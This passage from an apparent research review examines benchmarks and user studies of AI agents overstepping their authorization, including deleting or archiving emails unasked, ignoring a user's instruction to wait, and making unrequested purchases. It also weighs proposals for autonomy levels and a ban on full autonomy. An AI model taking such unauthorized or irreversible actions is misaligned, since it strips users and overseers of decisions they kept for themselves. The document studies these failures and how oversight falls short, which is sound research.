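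SNARE also adds pressure to the scenarios, such as a demonstration in five minutes. Another addition is the phrase "Feel free to clean up anything else", which an agent could reasonably take as permission. The scoring counts it as overstepping when the agent adds or deletes files without a request, even if the user would have accepted the change. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result an elicitation rate rather than an estimate of how common overstepping is. The result is close to the 19.2% in AuthorizationBench only by coincidence.

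OpenHands had the lowest rates of overstepping among the four agents in OverEager-Gen but the highest average in SNARE. With Sonnet 4.6, it overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OverEager-Gen and 42.8% in SNARE. The rule about added and deleted files probably explains part of the difference. Qu and colleagues also switched off confirmation prompts in OverEager-Gen, so its rates include actions that a user reviewing each one might have blocked. A user who chose an agent by its rank in either test would be relying heavily on that test's definition of overstepping.

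### Do tempting scenarios inflate the rates?

All these tests use scenarios chosen to tempt the agents, and most everyday tasks may contain no such temptation, so the percentages do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. AuthorizationBench, for example, began with cases in which agents had already overstepped. It therefore does not support Zhang and colleagues' statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them.

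In other tests, too, the results depend heavily on the scenarios. Cao and colleagues accepted a scenario only if the agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs, and they describe their benchmark as a stress test. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents security tasks with stated boundaries. When crossing a boundary was the only way to reach the goal, agents crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

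Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 10.2% of these episodes, or about 1,640, the agent had taken an action beyond the stated scope, so at most 8% of sessions contained such an action. The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.3% of episodes, but this category includes minor violations, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to. About 90% of all episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. These figures exclude anything the developers did not notice or did not mention to the agent, so the true rate of overstepping could be higher.

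In ordinary coding, agents can also look careful or careless depending on what researchers count. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) finds that, on one standard set of tasks, about 89% of the code agents wrote outside test files was necessary, compared with 86% for human developers. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents created unrequested test scripts or drafts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. Many developers would delete an extra draft, and some would welcome an extra test.

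Despite this objection, staged tests let researchers compare agents and conditions, just as a crash test shows what happens to different cars in the same collision without estimating how many drivers will crash. They can also show that overstepping was avoidable. In 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed from their benchmark, at least one run completed the task without overstepping, so most of the tasks did not force agents to break the limits.

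Agents could also do worse in real use than in AuthorizationBench in some ways. The benchmark limited runs to five minutes and 35 turns, whereas a personal agent may work for weeks. Short runs leave little time for permission to lapse between sessions or for a long series of small decisions to drift from the original request.

### Does overstepping matter without harm?

Zhang and colleagues open their paper with an invented user, Emily, who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Emily finds that she has lost only promotional emails, so the case resembles Yue's inbox incident without the damage. The researchers argue that this is still a problem, because unauthorized actions weaken the user's control and trust, and because people may be held responsible at work for what their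 agents do. Of the runs in which agents overstepped, 36.6% came from tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm, and a test based only on harm would miss them.

A critic could reply that Emily might be pleased. If she would have deleted the promotions anyway, the agent saved her a minute, and a rate that counts this the same as a leaked medical record is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. OverAct acknowledges this problem by distinguishing what the user's words literally authorize from what the user would want. Its human reviewers judged most of the extra requests for data to be unwanted or neutral, but a neutral rating is not an objection. A useful test should therefore report how serious the oversteps are, as well as their number.

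Still, the comparison between harmful and harmless actions supports Zhang and colleagues. Agents overstepped at a rate of 20.8% when the action was harmless and 17.9% when the same kind of action was harmful, a difference that may be due to chance. The rate should have dropped sharply if agents overstepped only when they recognized that nobody would mind. Emily therefore can't conclude from the loss of a few promotional emails that her agent can distinguish which emails are safe to delete.

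Another reason does not depend on future harm. Emily asked for suggestions so that she could decide what to delete. Even if the agent guessed her wishes perfectly, it made a decision she had kept for herself. This is separate from whether she would feel less in control, which AuthorizationBench could not measure because its users were simulated.

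## Experiments on what makes users feel in control

Perceived control is how much users feel they decide what an agent does, so researchers have to study real people to measure it, usually with a questionnaire. Actual control depends on whether users notice what the agent is doing and can stop or change it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured both, and people often felt in control even when they missed the agent's mistakes.

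### An agent that writes to colleagues and relatives

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the AuthorizationBench team) had 450 Americans use an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat. The chat was either a weekly update with two colleagues or a discussion of travel plans with two relatives. Software played the other people, mostly from a script. Beforehand, participants supplied real personal information, including facts they did not want these people to know.

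The experiment had a factorial design, which means that it varied two things at once and tested every combination. The researchers randomly assigned about 50 people to each of nine combinations of autonomy and personalization. There were three levels of autonomy:

- With no autonomy, the agent drafted each message and waited for the participant to approve or edit it.
- With risk-contingent autonomy, the agent sent messages by itself, but held back any that a separate language model judged to contain sensitive information until the participant approved them.
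- With full autonomy, the agent sent everything and the participant could only watch.

Personalization also had three levels. The agent could use all of the participant's information, everything except the sensitive facts, or none of it. After the chat, participants rated their privacy concern, their trust in the agent and their willingness to use it. They also rated how much control they felt, how useful the agent was, and whether they thought it had disclosed anything sensitive.

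Participants worried most about privacy when the agent had all their information. When it had none, privacy concern was about 2.1 points lower and trust was 1 point higher. Leaving out only the sensitive facts lowered concern by 1.4 points and raised trust by 0.9. These differences were much smaller under risk-contingent autonomy, so personalization worried people less when the agent returned control to them at sensitive moments.

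Risk-contingent autonomy also lowered concern by about 0.8 points and raised trust by 0.5 compared with approving every message. Full autonomy did not differ reliably from no autonomy on any of the three ratings.

Surprisingly, people felt more in control when they had less control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them, but the whole study took only 12 to 15 minutes, which left little time to tire. Participants may also have been reassured to see the agent hold back the messages they cared about, because this showed its judgement. They couldn't learn this from a pause if every message waited for approval.

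### Perceived control as the mechanism

To find out why risk-contingent autonomy had this effect, the researchers used moderated mediation. Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third. For example, giving an agent a user's secrets may make the user feel less in control, which may make them worry more about privacy. The mediation is moderated if its strength depends on something else, in this case the agent's autonomy.

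Let $X$ be 1 if the agent lacks the sensitive facts and 0 if it has everything. Let $W$ be 1 under risk-contingent autonomy and 0 when the participant approves every message. Perceived control $C$ and privacy concern $Y$ then follow two equations:

$C = a_0 + a_1X + a_2W + a_3XW$

$Y = b_0 + bC + \text{other effects}$

The effect of $X$ on concern through perceived control is $(a_1 + a_3W)\,b$. When participants approved every message, keeping the sensitive facts from the agent raised perceived control by 0.66 points ($a_1$), and each extra point of perceived control went with 0.48 points less concern ($b$). Multiplying the two gives a reduction in concern of about 0.3 points. Under risk-contingent autonomy, the same calculation gives a reduction of only 0.02 points. Participants already felt 0.48 points more in control there ($a_2$), so it mattered much less whether the agent knew the sensitive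 facts.

The researchers tested perceived usefulness and perceived disclosure as mechanisms in the same way. Both helped explain why people reacted badly to personalization, but neither effect changed much with the agent's autonomy. The researchers conclude that risk-contingent autonomy works only by raising perceived control.

That conclusion is too strong because the researchers randomly assigned the agent's autonomy but could not randomly assign how much control participants felt. Participants rated control, trust and concern in the same survey, so someone who liked the agent for another reason might have rated it favorably on all three. The estimates also leave room for other mechanisms. Risk-contingent autonomy lowered concern by an estimated 0.23 points through perceived control and by an estimated 0.65 points directly. The direct effect narrowly missed statistical significance, but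 that does not mean it was zero.

### Who noticed the leaks

Every participant whose agent had all their information saw it write at least one message containing something sensitive, but only 63% noticed. The share who noticed was 68% under risk-contingent autonomy, 62% when participants approved every message, and 58% under full autonomy.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that risk-contingent autonomy also makes oversight more effective. But each group had 50 people, so the percentages correspond to 34, 31 and 29 people, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The evidence that these users felt more in control is much stronger than the evidence that they noticed more.

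More worryingly, 38% of the people who approved every message did not recognize a leak of something they had marked as private only minutes earlier. They could have edited or refused any message, but this control didn't help with leaks they didn't notice.

Risk-contingent autonomy also depends on how well the detector works. When the researchers compared it with human judgements of all 2,250 messages, they found that it had raised three false alarms and missed 61 disclosures, catching about 84% of the sensitive messages. When the detector misses a disclosure, a risk-contingent agent sends the message without asking. Participants who experienced a missed warning trusted the agent 0.58 points less. The main results held for the 390 people who experienced no detector errors.

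### Supervising an agent on live websites

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent that operates a computer for the user. They tested them with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how the user delegated the work and how closely the user was engaged in it, and some were built around a plan.

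The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often users encountered a problematic action than on whether they corrected it. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users did not improve as much at intervening when they could see such an action.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 tasks and users correct half of these cases, leaving 20 uncorrected. If planning reduces the problematic cases to 20 and users still correct half, 10 remain uncorrected. Users are better off, but they are no more likely than before to stop a mistake they see the agent make.

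No strategy was rated best on every measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. Participants' comments suggested that to intervene, users needed to recognize when judgement was called for, as well as have the controls to act. For example, a stop button is little help to a user who sees the agent tick a box but doesn't know that the box starts a subscription.

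Human supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes tests with dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate people, such as terms hidden where few will look. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for them when they supervised an agent. They were willing to delegate tedious steps but not payments, and one wanted the agent to pause before every choice.

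### Letting users write the rules

A user who does not want to watch an agent work could set rules for it in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

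One group had to approve every action. For another, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten for the participant to decide, including all seven unrequested ones. Members of the last group set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Wrote own rules |
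|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests for approval | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between groups. But those who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference was statistically reliable compared with the group that approved everything, but not compared with the automatic review group once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Those who wrote rules received fewer requests than those who approved everything, but writing the rules took time, so they did not reliably save time over the whole day.

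The rules blocked little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This postponed the decision until the request came, and then they usually said yes. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", which would have blocked every attempt to read private information without affecting the assigned tasks.

It is unclear why people approved more requests under their own rules. They may see a request as more legitimate when it follows from a rule they wrote. The groups were also not fully comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules. Excluding these recruits gave a similar result, but left only 16 people in that group.

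These approvals may not be a loss of control. Someone who reads that the assistant wants to add $12 of travel insurance and agrees has authorized the purchase. Yan had also asked participants beforehand what they would want the assistant to do. The outcomes matched these preferences about 75% of the time for people who approved everything and 74% for those with automatic review. The group with rules did not differ reliably from the automatic-review group. The experiment therefore shows that people can feel in control while an agent goes well beyond its original task, but it does not show that the agent overrode their wishes. Participants also rated their control before they saw the final list of what the agent had done.

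### Does approving a plan improve the result?

Approving a plan falls between approving every action and writing general rules. The user sees the agent's plan and can correct it before the agent acts.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card, setting an alarm and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some neither. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models, and worked with simulated services.

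The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly without any help. The figure was 47% when people could only edit the plan, 53% when they could only check the actions and 56% when they could do both. None of these differences was reliable overall, but people's involvement raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others.

For a currency exchange, the agent's plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. The agent never succeeded at this task when people could not edit the plan, and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when they could. For setting an alarm, the original plan was correct, and the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not check the agent's actions, because some people's edits made the plan worse.

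Editing plans did not improve the results in this experiment, and it made the work more mentally demanding and lowered participants' confidence in the plans. Most participants could not tell which plans were flawed. Among those who could not edit plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task. He and colleagues think this was because even the flawed plans looked clear and logical.

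Letting people check each action as the agent worked helped in one case, planning a trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. The agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, even though its plan was correct. Checking the plan more carefully would not have caught this mistake, because the agent made it afterwards.

Results were more favourable in a study that used professional tools and a better interface. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 software developers each plan two new features for an unfamiliar program. The developers planned one feature with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and the other with Waypoint, the researchers' own tool, which highlights the plan's assumptions and lets users comment on particular parts of it. Agents then carried out all 32 plans by themselves.

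The developers felt more in control with Waypoint, rating it 4.13 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the ordinary mode. They were also more willing to let the agent proceed (3.88 compared with 3.38). But reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18 minutes, compared with 8 in the ordinary mode, including the time the agent spent on revisions. They did no better with Waypoint on a short quiz about the program and their plan.

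Every finished feature passed the researchers' tests, whichever tool the developer had used, and so did 16 features that agents built without a plan. Plan review improved confidence but not test results. The tests were too easy to reveal much about quality, since one feature passed even though the agent had built only the server part and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

A better measure of actual control was whether the agents did what the developers had asked for during the review, because it concerns the developers' own decisions and not only whether the program worked. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary mode. Most of the requests they ignored in the ordinary mode concerned testing and checking, which explains why the finished features could still pass.

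Waypoint may therefore have given developers more real control, but the review itself may not be the reason. The tool also makes the agent record evidence that it has met each requirement, which could have kept it on track. The requests also differed between the two tools, so Felder and colleagues report the counts without testing the difference.

People may misjudge what helps them most in a review. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Before giving their final judgement, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

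The questions about assumptions reduced people's acceptance of flawed work the most, and they did not increase mental effort. But participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by user satisfaction would have picked the less effective one.

### Confidence when nothing looks wrong

Many of these failures happen because the user sees no sign of a problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Looks Fine to Me*. Their 36 participants worked on programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or defective code that passed them.

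The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how vigilant people feel, behavioural oversight is what they do, and effective oversight is whether they find and fix the problem. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Many checked the code, but their checks were too general to reveal the defect, or they misread the evidence.

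Neither a questionnaire nor a count of clicks can show whether someone is supervising an agent well. In interviews before the experiment, one person described long exchanges with an agent in which they mostly gave replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". A log of those exchanges would show a very active user, even though most of the replies gave the agent little guidance.

Making an agent's work easier to inspect may not help users judge it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display of an agent's steps that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their judgements more accurate.

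A detector like the one in the group chat can help by showing users problems they would otherwise not notice. But users who come to rely on its warnings may stop reading everything else. They would then feel in control while missing whatever the detector missed.

### Short sessions and borrowed stakes

Most of these experiments lasted between ten minutes and little more than an hour, which is long enough to form an impression of an agent but not to get used to one. Claude Code users grow less careful as approval prompts accumulate, and Yue trusted her email agent because it had behaved well for weeks. Over weeks of use, people might feel more in control of an agent even as they lose control of it, but none of these studies followed anyone long enough to test this.

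The stakes were also low. Participants in the group chat supplied real secrets, but only software read them, and nobody in Yan's experiment could lose money or messages. Low stakes may make people less careful, though knowing that researchers are watching may have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues made the setting more realistic by using live websites, but participants did not have the same reasons to care as they would with their own accounts.

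These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. If people miss a leak of their own secret minutes after marking it as private, in a study that has just asked them about privacy, they could easily miss one on a busy day at work. The finding that risk-contingent autonomy makes people feel more in control is less certain to hold over time, because one embarrassing message that the detector missed could change their minds.

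The researchers also chose the tasks, so participants could gain or lose control only over how an agent carried out those tasks. Muse and dots can influence which tasks people take on as well.

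## Two proposals on how much autonomy to allow

In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington proposed that developers choose a level of autonomy for each agent and that outside bodies certify it. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued the same year that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends largely on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it works through thousands of sums with nobody watching.

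They name their five levels after the user's role, so at level 3 the user acts as a consultant to the agent.

| User's role | What the agent does | When the user is involved | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Throughout, since the user plans the work | Starting or approving each action |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Often, to divide up tasks and edit the agent's work | Taking over and handing back, with a shared view of progress |
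| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work | When the agent needs expertise or preferences | Giving detailed feedback and requesting changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until something blocks it | When it fails, needs a password or plans something consequential | Approving or refusing, and setting conditions for when it must ask |
| 5. Observer | Plans and does everything | Only to watch | An activity log and an emergency off switch |

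Suppose a user wants an agent to clear 3,000 old emails from an inbox. As an operator, the user decides to start with newsletters and asks the agent to find them. It lists 900 and deletes the ones the user picks. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan, assigns it the newsletters and receipts, and sorts the family emails personally. If the agent starts treating tax receipts as junk, the user can take over the receipts.

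As a consultant, the user answers questions such as "How long do you need to keep receipts?" The user can pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but may have no way to take over. As an approver, the user only says yes or no to a rule the agent has already chosen, such as "Delete all receipts older than three years?" This is quicker than answering an open question, but it is also easier to agree without thinking.

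A user who is only an observer comes back to a tidy inbox and a log. If the agent is deleting the wrong emails, the user can only shut it down. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where mistakes cannot affect anything outside, and for work that people would make worse by interfering. A study by He and colleagues gives a small example of such interference, in which people's edits spoiled an agent's correct plan for setting an alarm.

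Summer Yue meant to be at least an approver when she told her email agent to wait, but once the agent stopped following that instruction, she became an observer without a working off switch.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certificates to show other people an agent's level of autonomy. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would store it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

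An independent body would issue the certificate. The web version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. Changing the agent's specifications or environment, such as by adding a tool that can alter a database, could void the certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, though minor changes might get a faster review.

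Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer help until the agent reaches the threshold, and its level depends on how much help it needed.

This test mixes up capability and autonomy, which Feng and colleagues want to separate. Suppose two inbox agents ask before deleting anything but go ahead if nobody answers, as an early version of Friday did in Electric Elves. If the threshold is 90%, an agent that completes 95% of the tasks alone gets level 5. An agent that completes 70% alone, and 92% when a user rejects its worst ideas, gets level 4. Both delete emails without permission when the user is away, but the less capable agent gets the lower, more reassuring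 level. A certifier would learn more by leaving requests unanswered and counting how often the agent acted anyway.

The tests would also have to resemble real use, since a certifier with a small test inbox might have approved Yue's agent.

### Can one product have one level?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents, using public information rather than tests of their behaviour. Most covered a range of levels, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which ranged from level 2 to level 4. Its chat window also handles ordinary questions, so users may not realize when a request will lead to actions with real consequences. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, was at levels 1 to 3 while someone designed an agent and level 5 once the agent ran on automatic triggers.

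Settings make certification harder. A programmer who approves each of Claude Code's commands has a different role from one who uses auto mode, even if the model is the same. If a certificate gave the highest level that any setting allows, many products would get level 4 or 5, and users would learn little about the setting they use. Separate certificates for each setting would be more informative, but they could be hard to keep valid. For example, each app that a user connects to one of OpenAI's dots gives the agent new tools, and that kind of change could void a certificate.

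It makes more sense to assign levels of autonomy to kinds of action than to products. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers with three settings: the agent suggests, acts after approval, or acts automatically. The mine can choose a setting for each agent and each type of situation. The automatic setting covers only reversible actions that the mine has authorized in advance. Similarly, an inbox agent could label emails on its own but ask before sending one.

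Certificates could still help check that basic controls exist. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found no documented way to stop four others, including Breeze, even though these could run autonomously. Those four may have undocumented stop controls, but a developer seeking a certificate would have to demonstrate them, since Feng and colleagues require an off switch even at level 5.

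### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how far the AI model, rather than a person, controls what the program does. Their scale has five steps, illustrated here with email:

- A simple processor displays the model's output, such as a summary of an email, and the output has no effect on what the program does next.
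- In a router, the model chooses between paths that the developer wrote, such as filing an email under work or home.
- With a tool call, the model chooses a function and its inputs, such as a search for emails from a particular shop.
- In a multi-step agent, the model decides which of the available functions to run, in what order, and when to stop.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

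Mitchell and colleagues argue that at the first four steps, the developer controls the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could cause unforeseen security breaches. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, goes further, warning that such agents would be able to override all human control.

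Mitchell and colleagues weigh 14 values drawn from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports. In their analysis, the risks to privacy, safety and security grow as users cede control. Inaccuracy also does more harm, because an error at one step carries over into the next. For assistiveness, efficiency and relevance, both risks and benefits can grow. They worry most about safety, which can involve loss of life. They also warn that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right.

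They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer semi-autonomous agents that people can override. As a warning, they describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

### From rising risk to a ban

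Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that risk rises with autonomy on their reading of the literature, not on measured rates of harm at each level of autonomy. The claim is plausible, since an agent that can do more without a check can also do more damage.

Rising risk is not enough to justify a ban, either. Let $B_n$ be the benefit of an agent at step $n$ of their scale and $R_n$ the expected harm. Full autonomy is worse than the step below it only if

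$R_5 - R_4 > B_5 - B_4$

If risk rises, the left side is positive, but it could still be smaller than the right. Mitchell and colleagues say there is no clear benefit at the highest level of autonomy, but their detailed table lists "complete automation of complex processes" as a benefit of that level.

The same reasoning applies whenever a user gives up some control. Suppose a user spends five seconds checking each of 300 proposed email deletions, 25 minutes in total, and catches every mistake. Without these checks, the agent wrongly deletes three emails, and the user spends two minutes restoring each one. The expected harm rises from nothing to six minutes, but the user still saves 19 minutes. If the deletions are permanent and one of the three emails contains a signed contract, the user would have done better to check.

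Mitchell and colleagues' better argument is that full autonomy differs in kind, because no limit set by people would hold. If that were true, the possible harm would have no obvious ceiling. But a limit outside the agent, such as read-only access to a mailbox, also applies to code the agent writes, unless that code exploits a flaw in the service or gets in another way.

Their definition allows this reply. They describe fully autonomous agents as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which seems to exclude an agent confined by secure external limits. On that reading, the ban covers only agents that can escape their limits, which makes it much easier to defend. Their table is broader. Its top level includes any agent that creates and runs new code, which would include Claude Code even when a programmer approves every command.

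Another reply is that a human who must approve an agent's actions may not really control it. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also point out that an agent that needs one easy approval to do something risky is about as dangerous as one that needs none. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports this reply.

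This is a strong objection to approving every action, but a weaker one to the ban, because Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable overrides and clear boundaries, which do not require constant prompts. In their missile example, people found the error by comparing independent sources, not by approving hundreds of routine requests.

The last reply is that reversible tasks may need little supervision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether someone can undo an action does not depend on who authorized it. Mitchell and colleagues' table links the two, listing errors as reversible at the router step and beyond correction under full autonomy. But a deleted email is just as easy to restore from the trash whether or not a person approved the deletion, as long as the agent cannot empty the trash.

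The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a company that considers reversibility when deciding how much an agent may do. Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

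Password resets are only partly reversible, though Dayos treats them as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back but cannot undo what the impostor has already read. The reply therefore works only if "reversible" covers an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

### What each proposal would allow

The two scales measure different things, so they can rank the same inbox agents in opposite orders.

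| Inbox agent | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lists emails for the user to delete | User as operator | Allowed |
| Has a fixed delete function and never asks | User as observer; the risks may well outweigh the benefits | A multi-step agent, so outside the ban |
| Writes deletion scripts, and the user approves each one | User as approver, or a lower level | At the top of their table, though arguably outside their definition |
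| Writes and runs scripts with full access and never asks | User as observer; the risks may well outweigh the benefits | Nobody should develop it |

The ban doesn't cover the agent with the fixed delete function, even though that agent could empty the whole mailbox. Mitchell and colleagues would still want a person to be able to override it. The agent that writes scripts under supervision is probably safer for the emails, but a careless approval could let it affect other files on the computer. Feng and colleagues' levels don't reflect that danger, because they treat the reach of an agent's tools as part of its agency.

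Neither proposal rules out an email agent that has a few fixed functions, labels messages freely, moves unwanted ones to the trash, and asks once before permanently deleting a batch. Yue's agent, which ran its own commands in a terminal, was at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Mitchell and colleagues would probably have objected to its access before it deleted anything, whereas applying Feng and colleagues' levels would have meant asking whether it really waited for approval.

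### Levels in official guidance and later research

Singapore's government launched its framework in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The May version describes four degrees of human involvement, citing the essay by Feng and colleagues. They range from an agent that proposes while a human operates to one that operates while a human observes. The framework has no separate level for the essay's consultant role. Instead, people who collaborate with an agent can take over its work or pause it and request a change.

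IMDA also advises organizations to require approval for irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending messages. For OpenClaw, the agent Yue used, it recommends enforcing approval through software where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. It gives meeting scheduling as an example of an easily reversible task, because the agent can reschedule after a mistake. Tambe's cancelled meeting with the division director suggests that colleagues may not consider such mistakes easy to reverse.

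IMDA suggests detecting rubber-stamping by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a low rejection rate does not prove carelessness, so organizations would also need to add a few test requests that people should refuse.

In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added an addendum on agents to its technical standard for government AI. The addendum has no numbered levels, but it requires agencies to keep a human in the loop or on the loop. The measures it lists include a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. This resembles Mitchell and colleagues' demand for human control, but the addendum doesn't forbid agents to write code. It is less clear whether an observer with only an off switch would count as on the loop.

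*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to rate agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter governance at higher levels. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a different scale, based on how much accountability an organization is willing to accept for an agent. The permitted level depends on the whole setting, including the harness and the organization's procedures. For example, people can reverse a coding agent's changes to a repository, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process.

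*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales based on the user's role with scales based on the agent's role or task performance. A contract or regulation that limits an agent to "level 4" therefore has to specify the scale.
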